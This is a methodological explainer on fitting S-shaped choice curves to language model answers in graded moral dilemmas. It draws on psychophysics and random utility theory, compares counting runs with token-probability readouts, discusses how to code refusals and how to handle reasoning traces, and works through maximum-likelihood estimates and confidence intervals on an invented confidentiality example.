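# Fitting choice curves to language model answers in graded dilemmas

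## Graded dilemmas and the S-shaped choice curve

A graded dilemma is a two-option conflict of values that a researcher puts to a language model many times while raising one stake step by step. For example, the model might have to choose between keeping a promise and helping strangers, with the number of strangers as the stake. Most answers usually favour the promise at low stakes and the strangers at high stakes. In between, the share favouring the strangers rises along an S-shaped curve. This choice curve gives the probability of choosing one option as a function of the stake level. Psychologists used such curves long before language models existed and call them psychometric functions.

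Researchers summarise the curve by fitting a two-parameter formula. The 50 percent point is the stake at which the fitted curve gives both options equal probability, and the slope is how fast the probabilities shift as the stake grows. Many readers interpret the 50 percent point as an indifference rate, the stake at which the model values the two options equally, and the slope as a measure of decisiveness. Both interpretations come from research on people and rely on an assumption about why one person answers the same question differently on different days.

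### The running example

In an invented example, a user has told an assistant something in confidence, and revealing it would spare N people a night in hospital. The prompt asks the assistant to answer "keep" or "reveal". Only N changes between versions of the prompt, taking the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Because N doubles at each step, it is convenient to measure the stakes by the number of doublings, x = log2 N, which runs from 0 for one person to 6 for 64 people.

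Suppose the model answers "reveal" at N = 8. Taken at face value, this means its rate of exchange is at most eight people per broken confidence. An assistant that gives confidences no weight would also answer "reveal", and an assistant that reveals in only three runs out of ten would sometimes do so. If the model also answers "keep" at N = 4, the range narrows to between four and eight people, but only if both answers would stay the same on a repeat, and language models' answers often change. The researcher therefore needs several stake levels to find where the answers switch, and many runs at each level to estimate the share that end in "reveal".

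### The logistic and probit curves

The usual formula for that share is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − m)))

Here p is the probability of "reveal", m is the 50 percent point in doublings, and b is the slope. At x = m the exponent is zero and p is one half. Solving for the exponent gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = b(x − m)

The left side is the log-odds of revealing, which is the logarithm of the chance of revealing divided by the chance of the other answer. Each doubling of N adds b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b).

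The midpoint m is the value of x at which p is 50 percent. An m of 3 corresponds to 2 to the power 3, or eight people. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is b/4 per doubling, so with b = 1 it rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per doubling. Changing m shifts the whole curve sideways, while changing b alters its steepness around the midpoint.

The probit curve has the same outline but uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the running total of the area under a bell curve:

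p = Φ((x − m) / s)

The spread s, measured in doublings, has the opposite effect to the slope, so a large s makes the curve shallow. The table shows the share of "reveal" answers under each formula when m is 3.

| N | x | Logistic, b = 1 | Logistic, b = 2 | Probit, s = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% | 12% | 28% |
| 8 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
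| 16 | 4 | 73% | 88% | 72% |
| 32 | 5 | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| 64 | 6 | 95% | 99.8% | 96% |

The logistic curve with b = 1 and the probit curve with s = 1.7 differ by at most about one percentage point at each of the seven levels. Telling them apart would take a thousand or more runs at every level, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

### From lifted weights to values

Curves of this kind come from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner named in his *Elemente der Psychophysik* of 1860. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly compares a standard weight with a second weight and reports which feels heavier. As the second weight increases, the share of trials in which it is judged heavier rises along an S-shaped curve. Judgements of brightness produce similar curves. The 50 percent point marks the weight that feels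 equal to the standard, and a steeper curve means the person can detect smaller differences.

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* extended this reasoning to things that can't be physically measured. One observer can judge the same pair differently at different times, so Thurstone concluded that the impression a thing makes fluctuates around a most common value. The share of judgements that favour A over B then measures how far apart their most common values are, relative to the fluctuation. The distance grows as the share rises from half towards 100 percent. In the simplest version of the law, where the fluctuations are equal and independent, the distance is √2 times the normal deviate that corresponds to the share. A share of 76 percent therefore puts two things about one standard deviation of fluctuation apart.

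Thurstone tried this on moral judgement in the same year. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he had 266 students underline the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences. Of these students, 75.4 percent considered forgery more serious than bootlegging. From the scale he built using all the pairs, Thurstone calculated that 83 percent should consider seduction more serious than forgery, and 82 percent had done so. Since the scale came from the same answers, this agreement showed only that it was consistent with them. He also acknowledged as a weakness that the theory describes one observer who repeats his judgements several hundred times, while the data came from 266 people who had each judged a pair once.

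In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone described the shares as proportions of similar judgements, with no objective standard for calling any of them correct. The same is true of the choice between keeping the confidence and keeping people out of hospital. But a graded dilemma, like the weights experiment, has the advantage that the researcher sets one quantity, here N, and knows it exactly, whereas Thurstone had to work out every offence's position from the answers alone. Only the weight of the confidence is unknown, and the 50 percent point expresses it as a number of people kept out of hospital.

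The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached a similar result in a different way in 1959. As the economist McFadden recounts in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), Luce started from the axiom that the relative odds between two options stay the same when further options become available. It follows that each option has a positive strength, and that the probability of choosing it equals its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. If each strength has the form exp(V), where V is the option's value, the probability of choosing one of two options is a logistic function of the difference in their values.

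In the 1970s, McFadden used this mathematics to forecast demand for BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. He estimated how travellers weighed time, cost and walking distance by looking at the trips they made. He later reported in Access Magazine that his team had forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, against an official forecast of about 15 percent, and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, having overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses, errors that roughly cancelled. A choice model can thus predict shares very well even when some of its weights are wrong, which is a reason to be careful about reading any single fitted number as a value.

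### How noise on value produces the curve

Thurstone and McFadden both used what economists now call a random utility model. The chooser attaches a value to each option, random noise raises or lowers each value, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. If V_R and V_K are the values of revealing and keeping, and e_R and e_K are the noise on each, the chooser reveals when V_R + e_R exceeds V_K + e_K, or equivalently when e_K − e_R is less than d = V_R − V_K. The shape of the choice curve depends on how e_K − e_R varies from one occasion to the next.

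Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell with a long right tail, in which the probability that the noise stays below e is exp(−exp(−e/g)), where g sets the spread. Take g = 1 first. For a given e_R, revealing wins with probability exp(−exp(−(e_R + d))). Averaging this over e_R, which has density exp(−e_R) exp(−exp(−e_R)), and substituting t = exp(−e_R) leaves a simple integral over t from zero to infinity:

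∫ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

For any other spread g, d/g replaces d. If the value difference grows by a fixed amount k with every doubling of N and is zero at m, then d = k(x − m), and the choice curve is the logistic curve with b = k/g. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) gives the same formula for any number of options and describes the limit in which the noise shrinks to zero and the chooser always takes the option with the highest value. In the dilemma, the S would then become a vertical step at m.

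If the noise on each option is normal and independent with standard deviation g, the difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation g√2, and the probability of revealing is Φ(k(x − m)/(g√2)). This is the probit formula with s = g√2/k. Thurstone writes the √2 as 1.4142.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, covers both cases with one expression, in which the probability of preferring one thing to another is a function F of the difference in their worth. In one example, 303 students in Vienna chose between universities for a semester abroad. The fitted worths were 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, so the predicted share for London is Φ(0.421), or 66 percent. In the raw count, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference, which also gives London 66 percent if the undecided are split evenly. Cattelan also notes that comparisons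 have no zero point, so a student who likes all the universities and a student who dislikes them all can give identical answers. Similarly, an assistant's choices between keeping and revealing don't show whether it rates either course as good.

The fit also does not separate k from g, because only their ratio enters b. A steep curve may mean that value climbs quickly with the number of people, or that there is little noise. The fit does not identify the type of noise either. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, a 1977 paper, proved that noise distributions other than the Gumbel also lead to Luce's rule for choices between pairs, and that only the Gumbel does so once there are three options. A graded dilemma has two options, so a good logistic fit is no evidence of Gumbel noise.

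### Why the same prompt gets different answers

In a person the noise is a hypothesis. In a language model part of it is a known step in the software. The model emits text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

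Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that the researcher can often set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next. Two runs of an identical prompt can end differently because the draws differ. (Statisticians also use "logit" for the log-odds. The two uses meet at T = 1, where the difference between the logits of two tokens is the log-odds of one against the other.)

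Suppose the whole answer is a single token, "reveal" has a logit one point above "keep", and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then answers "reveal" in 73 percent of runs at T = 1, 88 percent at T = 0.5, and nearly all runs close to T = 0, even though the model itself is unchanged. If the model writes out some reasoning first, sampling affects that text too, so a run that happens to open with a sentence about trust may reach a different answer than one that opens with the patients.

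Softmax has the form of Luce's rule, with exp(z_i/T) as the strengths. Wikipedia's *Luce's choice axiom* dates the function to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics. Softmax also matches McFadden's formula, with T in place of the noise spread g, but the shared formula does not establish that a language model is a random utility chooser or that its logits are values. Softmax converts two logits into a probability, but it does not make their difference grow by a constant amount with each doubling of N, which a logistic curve in x requires. A token's logit may also be high for reasons unrelated to confidences or hospitals, such as the answer's position in the list of options.

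### The borrowed assumption

Researchers have disagreed about the source of randomness in human choice. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychological tradition treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic, while McFadden's approach treated each individual's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot observe. McFadden pointed out that the two views are formally equivalent. One subject who draws new values for every choice produces the same choice frequencies as many subjects with fixed but differing values who each choose once.

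The frequencies on the curve with m = 3 and b = 1 could come from one assistant that values a confidence at eight nights in hospital and wavers around that rate. They could equally come from a hundred assistants that never waver, 27 of them with a switching point at or below four people and another 27 with one above sixteen. Eight would then be the group's median, but few of its members would have that rate. An experimenter can distinguish these cases in people by testing one person many times, but it is less clear what would count as one person with a language model, since every run starts afresh from the same prompt and can differ from the first token on.

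Inferring a rate of exchange from a choice curve therefore requires an assumption borrowed from the study of people, that varied answers reflect noise around a stable valuation. Whether or not this holds for a language model, m is the point where its answers to this prompt divide evenly at this temperature, and more runs locate that point more precisely. But m estimates the model's indifference rate only if the assumption holds, which needs to be tested.

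## Turning model answers into choice frequencies

Each point on a choice curve is an estimate of p, the probability that the model chooses "reveal" at one stake level. A researcher can estimate p by sending the same prompt many times and counting the replies that choose "reveal", which gives a sampled frequency. A researcher can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer tokens before one is sampled. This token-probability readout is far more precise, but it measures the model's choice only if the researcher reads the right token, and these probabilities are no longer available for several leading models.

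### Counting repeated runs

If k of n runs end in "reveal", the estimate of p is k/n, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and 50 runs, the standard error is 0.07, so a measured share of 50 percent is compatible with a true share from about 36 to 64 percent. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so every run needs a fresh conversation. If a researcher asks for fifty answers in one reply, each answer depends on the ones before it.

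Counting works worst near the ends of the curve, where one answer is rare. If p is the probability of "reveal" on each run, the probability of seeing no "reveal" in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For 50 runs, this is 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent, so 50 "keep" answers in a row show only that p is below about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

| Runs | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Upper limit on p if no run gives "reveal" |
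|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.3% |

In the running example, where m = 3, fifty runs at N = 1 would contain no "reveal" 88 percent of the time if b were 2, and 99 percent of the time if b were 3. A count of zero at that level therefore barely helps distinguish the two slopes. Its log-odds are also minus infinity, which rules out any fit that works directly on log-odds.

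Measuring how often a model gives a rare answer by counting takes many runs. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) rejects counting for this reason in a study of how a model spreads its choices over 300 airports. It estimates that reliable figures for the unpopular airports would take thousands of calls per distribution.

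### Reading the answer token

When the whole reply is one word, the model has already computed everything the researcher wants to know before the software draws that word. The readout takes the probabilities of the two answer tokens and renormalises them so that they add up to one:

p = P("reveal") / (P("reveal") + P("keep"))

Programming interfaces usually return the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs. If the log-probability is close to 0 for "keep" and −13.8 for "reveal", then p is about one in a million. A researcher who counted answers would need three million runs without a single "reveal" to show that p was that low.

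Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method on five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. Each prompt described two wrongs, labelled 1 and 2, and asked for only the number of the worse one. On average, the two labels together held 98.4 percent of the probability in Llama 4, 98.9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 99.99 percent in GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074 percent. Because so little probability fell outside the two labels, renormalising barely changed the result.

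A readout without sampling error can still misrepresent the model's values, because it is exact only for one wording of one prompt. Wasson and colleagues presented every pair of wrongs in both orders. The wrongs came in six blocks of decreasing severity, and each block covered every pairing of seven moral principles. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, swapping the order of the two wrongs changed how the model ranked the principles or where its choices formed cycles. Neither more runs nor a more precise readout would remove this order bias.

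Averaging can hide the bias. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the twelve readouts for each pair of principles, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's twelve separate sets of choices. The fourth, Gemini, showed two forms of consistency in its averages but only one in the separate sets. In a graded dilemma, the results for each order of "keep" and "reveal" are therefore worth keeping alongside their mean.

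### When the answer comes later in the reply

Many models begin with words like "I would" or "Based on the information provided" and give their choice several words later. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, therefore read the probabilities at the "pivot token", the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. In "I would keep this to myself", the pivot token is "keep". They call the renormalised probabilities at that token the "model belief". The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything in the everyday sense.

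The text before the pivot token differs from run to run, so the readout differs too. Call that text G, and write q(G) for the renormalised probability of "reveal" after it:

q(G) = P("reveal" | G) / (P("reveal" | G) + P("keep" | G))

Once the model has written G and is about to name an option, q(G) is exactly the chance that this run ends in "reveal". The overall chance of "reveal" is the average of q(G) over all the texts the model might write, weighted by how often it writes them:

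E[q(G)] = p

So the average readout equals the share of "reveal" answers over infinitely many runs. The proof requires the software to draw tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, which means a temperature of 1 and no truncation (discarding unlikely tokens before the draw). At any other temperature, the software generates the opening texts with different frequencies, and the average readout may not equal the share of "reveal" answers.

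Sun and Zhang also prove that the readout never needs more runs than counting does. The reason is visible in how the variance of a single counted answer splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

The left side is the variance of one counted answer, and Var(q) is the variance of one readout. The difference, E[q(1 − q)], is the variance from sampling the pivot token, which the readout avoids. If the opening text hardly affects the choice, Var(q) is small and a few readouts are enough. If the opening text already determines the choice, q is close to 0 or 1 in every run and the readout reduces the variance by almost nothing.

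### The diaper-price study

To see how large the saving is in practice, Sun and Zhang told GPT-4o that it was in a shop buying diapers and asked it to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times. The experiment has the same structure as a graded dilemma, with price as the quantity that varies.

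GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers below 30 cents and chose it about half the time at 34 cents. After that, the share fell unevenly, with slight rises at 35 and 40 cents. Sun and Zhang suggest this may be because round numbers are more common in written text. The most frequent reply began with "I would choose", followed by the code for bold type and the letter P, and the pivot token was on average about the sixth token. At each price, the average readout and the share of answers were almost identical.

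The readouts varied much less from run to run than the answers did. Averaged over all prices, the variance was 0.1109 for a single answer and 0.0046 for a single readout, a ratio of 24. Sun and Zhang then fitted a logit model to 13 of the prices. Its slope, the change in the log-odds of Pampers against Huggies for each extra cent, was −0.463 on all the data. To come within 10 percent of that value 95 percent of the time, they needed 5 runs at each price with readouts and 93 with counted answers. To come within 5 percent, they needed 16 and 383. From these results they claim that readouts cut the computation by a factor of about 20.

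With one run at each price, the average fitted slope was −0.468 from readouts and −8.754 from counted answers, so readouts help most when there are few runs. By 100 runs, both methods gave nearly the same slope, and counted answers predicted the shares at the three remaining prices at least as well as readouts did. The factor of 20 also comes from one model that wrote a few routine words before naming a brand. A model may write a longer and more varied opening when answering a moral dilemma, which would raise Var(q) and lower that factor.

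Readouts from hosted models can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Sun and Zhang found this with GPT-4o even at a temperature of 0, and they think the way OpenAI runs the model may be the cause. Wasson and colleagues, by contrast, expect the same prompt to give the same probabilities every time. Repeating the readout a few times for the same prompt shows whether the variation matters.

### Reading the wrong probabilities

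The proof applies to the pivot token, but a common shortcut is to read the probabilities of the two labels at the first token, regardless of where the model gives its answer. Suppose the model nearly always begins its reply with "I", while "reveal" has a probability of 0.002 as the first word and "keep" has 0.001. Renormalising gives p = 67 percent, which describes only the 0.3 percent of replies that would start with a label. Researchers can detect this problem from the sum of the two probabilities before renormalising, so they should report that sum for each stake level.

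Several tokens can also stand for one option. Suppose the model gives "keep" a probability of 0.40, "reveal" 0.30 and "Reveal" 0.25. Counting only the lower-case spellings makes p 43 percent, while including the capitalised one makes it 58 percent. If "Reveal" made up the same proportion of "reveal" answers at every stake level, leaving it out would lower all the log-odds by 0.61. With b = 1, this would move the 50 percent point from 8 people to about 12, and the error would not be visible in the shape of the curve.

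Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) handled this in *Survey Response Generation* by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that identified the same option, such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" for a vote for Donald Trump. The opposite problem arises when both labels begin with the same token, so the first token doesn't distinguish between them. Sun and Zhang's definition then extends the pivot to the shortest sequence of tokens that identifies one option. Using single digits or letters as labels avoids both problems, but a model may favour "A" or "1" regardless of which option it stands for.

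Another limit is that the interface often returns only the few most probable tokens. Wasson and colleagues received five from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, eight from Grok and twenty from Gemini. If "reveal" is not among five returned tokens and the fifth has a probability of 0.0004, then the probability of "reveal" is at most 0.0004. It also can't exceed 1 minus the combined probability of the five. The readout can therefore resolve probabilities as small as one in a million only when the interface returns both options.

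Gu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, set the probability of any option missing from the top five tokens to zero, after finding that those tokens held nearly all the probability. This did little harm in their experiments, where the probabilities of interest were 10 percent or more. At the low end of a choice curve, however, it would turn a small probability into an exact zero, so it is better to record the upper limit on that probability.

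### First tokens and finished answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the shortcut in *My Answer is C*. They put 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys to six open models, with the options in ten different orders. They then compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the one the model chose in its written reply. The two differed in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 percent for the largest.

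Refusals explained much of the mismatch but not all of it. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4 percent of the opinion questions. On a general-knowledge test, it refused every question about moral scenarios, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer to each. The prompt's wording also mattered. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded the largest Llama 2 model as choosing C about 85 percent of the time, although its written replies were spread more evenly. The first-token share for C was 32.1 percent when the prompt had no sample question and told the model to start with a single letter.

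These results are compatible with Sun and Zhang's. Sun and Zhang read the probabilities at the point where the model makes its choice, whereas Wang and colleagues show what can happen when a researcher reads them earlier. Wang and colleagues compared only the top option under each method. Fitting a choice curve requires the probability itself, so a readout could correctly identify the more likely option at every stake level and still give the wrong slope.

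Newer models often follow instructions about format more closely. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the moral of a fable by its letter. They reported that in open models, the letter probabilities and the first generated token gave equivalent results. But they set the temperature to 0 where they could, which makes the first generated token the one with the highest probability, so the agreement shows only that the models started with a letter. It doesn't show that a longer answer would have reached the same conclusion.

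Ahnert and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families played survey respondents. They generated 32 million answers using eight methods and compared them with real people's answers. First-token methods could match the others on larger models but did badly on smaller ones, partly because they produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models.

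The first-token methods were also less stable when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their names with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, first-token probabilities scored 0.27 for the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. Adding the opening "My answer is" raised the score only to 0.32. A method that forced the model to fill in a fixed form with one of the valid options scored 0.74. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for putting questionnaires to language models, also advises against token-probability methods and recommends forced formats. It also compares eight methods on ten open models, so it probably draws on the same work and adds little independent evidence.

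Both comparisons test how well a method predicts people's answers, not how well it measures a model's own choices. The instability still matters because a choice curve that moves when "keep" and "reveal" swap places can't give a single rate of exchange.

Researchers can also get a number from one run by asking the model to state a percentage for each option. Ahnert and colleagues found that stated percentages best matched the spread of answers in groups of people. But these percentages may not match the model's own choices. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama 3.3 70B spread its percentages over many airports but chose very few when asked repeatedly to pick one, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.

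### Parsing replies and coding refusals

Counting answers avoids the problem of finding the right token, but a person or program has to decide which option each reply gives. A program that searches for the word "reveal" will misclassify "I would not reveal it". Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and tried several automatic methods on part of them. String matching was right 55 percent of the time. A Mistral model with four examples in its prompt was right 72 percent of the time. The same model reached 96 percent after training on 80 labelled replies and 99 percent after training on 1,000.

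Parsing errors change the fitted curve in a predictable way. If the program misreads a fraction e of the replies in both directions, the measured share is

e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.05, a curve that should run from 0 to 100 percent runs from 5 to 95. The point where it crosses 50 percent stays in place, but the curve looks shallower, which makes the model seem less decisive. If the program misreads "keep" more often than "reveal", the 50 percent point moves as well. Checking some replies by hand at every stake level shows whether the program misreads one answer more often than the other.

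Researchers need a rule for counting refusals before the experiment starts. Suppose at N = 16 the model answers "reveal" in 24 of 50 runs, "keep" in 11, and declines to choose in 15. Leaving out the refusals gives 24 of 35, or 69 percent. Counting them as "keep" gives 24 of 50, or 48 percent, which puts the 50 percent point above 16 people instead of below it. One reason to leave refusals out is that they don't show the researcher that the model weighed the confidence against the patients. One reason to count them as "keep" is that an assistant that declined in real use would, in effect, have kept the confidence.

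It is safest to fit the curve to the "keep" and "reveal" answers and report the share of refusals separately for each stake level. If that share is the same at every level, it belongs to the lapse rate, the part of the answers that doesn't depend on the stake. If it rises with N, the curve is fitted to a shrinking and perhaps unusual selection of runs.

Forcing the model to give a valid option removes refusals and most parsing problems, but p then describes what the model chooses when it can't decline. The token-probability readout has the same effect less visibly, because renormalising over "keep" and "reveal" drops any probability the model would have given to a refusal.

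### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Ahnert and colleagues read the answer probabilities of such models at the first token after the trace. That number depends on the particular trace. To get p, the researcher has to average over the traces the model might have written:

p = Σ P(trace) × P("reveal" | trace)

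Suppose that with eight patients, 60 percent of the model's reasoning traces end by favouring disclosure, and the model then answers "reveal" with a probability of 99.9 percent. The other 40 percent end by favouring confidentiality, and the probability of "reveal" is then 0.1 percent. Over many runs, the model reveals about 60 percent of the time. A researcher who reads the probability after a single trace will see either 99.9 or 0.1 percent, and will wrongly conclude that the model is almost certain about the dilemma.

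In this example, one counted answer has a variance of 0.240 and one readout has a variance of 0.239, so the readout saves less than 1 percent of the runs, whereas Sun and Zhang saved about 95 percent. Counting has the practical benefit of averaging over traces automatically, because each run produces a new one.

The average has to be taken over probabilities. The log-odds after the two kinds of trace are about 6.9 and −6.9, and their weighted average is 1.38, which converts to a probability of 80 percent, while averaging the probabilities gives 60 percent. A researcher who averages stored log-odds will overstate how strongly the model leans towards one option.

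An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows the same effect in ordinary text. They gave eight models a list of numbers with a probability for each, for example 70 percent for the number 2 and 10 percent each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked for a long series drawn from those probabilities. Averaged over the whole series, the token probabilities were close to the frequencies of the numbers, typically differing by about 0.04 or less for each number. At single steps, however, the most probable number in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and two DeepSeek models usually had a probability above 0.9, even in a task where no number was supposed to exceed 20 percent. The numbers already written largely determined the next one, much as a trace can determine the answer.

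Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by switching reasoning off in all five models. They acknowledge that their results therefore capture only a single point before any deliberation, and that models have reached different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first. Sun and Zhang point out that the company may not release a reasoning model's trace, and that a model that goes back and forth between the options may have no clear pivot token. Asking for the decision first solves the pivot token problem, but the resulting curve describes a model that answers without thinking the case through.

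### Which models still give access

For several leading closed models, researchers can now estimate choice frequencies only by counting the models' answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit the temperature and log-probability settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The guide therefore implies that researchers can still set a temperature and read token probabilities on those two models with reasoning switched off.

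Wasson and colleagues' study left out Anthropic's Claude models because they don't provide token probabilities. At least some versions no longer let users control temperature either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model no longer supports temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings limit which tokens can be drawn. OpenRouter says the same of Claude Opus 4.7, and warns that both models will ignore these settings. A researcher who asks for a temperature of 0.5 may therefore get a full set of answers at some other temperature, with no error message.

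Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. The feature returns the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt reports receiving no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user quotes an error message that log-probabilities are not supported for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and a reply adds that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well. These are individual reports and they disagree about 2.5, so it is sensible to send a test request first.

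Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without depending on a provider's settings. Wasson and colleagues ran Llama 4 on their own machines and read the logits for the whole vocabulary in one pass, without generating any text. With such a model, a researcher can also set the temperature, save every reasoning trace, and check the logits against counted answers at a few stake levels before relying on them for the rest.

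## Fitting the curve and its uncertainty

In an invented example, a researcher runs each version of the confidence dilemma 50 times, and the assistant reveals the confidence 1, 2, 9, 25, 41, 48 and 49 times as N doubles from 1 to 64. A logistic fit puts the 50 percent point at m = 3, or eight people, with a 95 percent interval of about 6.8 to 9.4 people. The slope b is about 1.48 per doubling. These figures also depend on choices the researcher makes before fitting, such as the scale for the stakes and the treatment of refusals.

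| N | x | "Reveal" in 50 runs | Number expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 25 | 25.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 41 | 40.7 |
| 32 | 5 | 48 | 47.5 |
| 64 | 6 | 49 | 49.4 |

### The likelihood

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed counts most probable. If the runs are independent and each ends in "reveal" with probability p_i at stake level i, the probability of k_i "reveal" answers in n_i runs is proportional to p_i^k_i (1 − p_i)^(n_i − k_i). Multiplying over the seven levels and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood:

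ℓ(m, b) = Σ [k_i log p_i + (n_i − k_i) log(1 − p_i)] + constant

Here p_i is the height of the logistic curve at x_i. The algebra is easier if the log-odds are written as a straight line, c + bx, with intercept c = −bm. Setting the two derivatives to zero then gives

Σ n_i p_i = Σ k_i and Σ x_i n_i p_i = Σ x_i k_i

The fitted curve must therefore predict the observed total of 175 "reveal" answers and the observed total of 793 when each of those answers is weighted by its x. These equations have no closed-form solution, so software solves them by iteration. The result is b = 1.478 and c = −4.433, which gives m = −c/b = 3. The 50 percent point falls exactly on eight people only because the invented counts are symmetric about that level.

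Maximum likelihood gives most weight to the levels where the answers are mixed. A level's weight in the fit is n p(1 − p), which is 12.5 at N = 8 and about 0.6 at N = 1. The same weights determine the standard errors through the information matrix, a two-by-two matrix with entries Σ n p(1 − p), Σ n p(1 − p)x and Σ n p(1 − p)x². Its inverse contains the variances of c and b and their covariance. For these data the standard error is 0.15 for b and 0.48 for c, and the covariance is −0.068. The 95 percent interval for the slope is 1.18 to 1.77.

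### An interval for the 50 percent point

The 50 percent point is a ratio of two estimates, so its standard error takes one more step. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimates, which gives

Var(m) ≈ [Var(c) + 2m Cov(c, b) + m² Var(b)] / b²

With the figures above, the standard error of m is 0.117 doublings. The interval is 3 ± 0.23 doublings, or 6.8 to 9.4 people, and it extends further above eight than below because the calculation is in doublings. A researcher who used only the two standard errors and left out the covariance would get a much wider interval, from 4.4 to 14.7 people.

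Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation. It keeps every value of m at which the data don't reject log-odds of zero, meaning every m that satisfies

(c + bm)² ≤ 1.96² [Var(c) + 2m Cov(c, b) + m² Var(b)]

This is a quadratic inequality in m, and for the running example it also gives 6.8 to 9.4. The two methods give noticeably different intervals when the slope is poorly known. With only five runs at each level and the same fitted curve, the delta method would give 4.8 to 13.2 people and Fieller's method 4.2 to 15.3. If the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, Fieller's set has no finite upper or lower limit. This is correct because the curve might be flat, but the delta method would still give a finite interval.

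A third method is the bootstrap, which simulates the experiment many times. In *The psychometric function II* (2001), Wichmann and Hill recommend it over standard errors of the kind used above, which assume a large amount of data. A typical perception experiment has only 4 to 10 stimulus levels with 20 to 100 trials at each, and the running example is of that size. In the version they prefer, the parametric bootstrap, the computer draws new counts at each level from the fitted curve, refits the curve, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the refitted values of m form the interval.

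The alternative, the non-parametric bootstrap, draws new counts from the observed shares. If all 50 runs at a level gave "keep", every simulated data set would also contain 50 "keep" answers there, as though the other answer had zero probability. The parametric version avoids this but depends on the fitted curve being close to the true one. To test this dependence, Wichmann and Hill repeat the simulation from eight other curves with slightly different parameters and suggest keeping the widest of the nine intervals.

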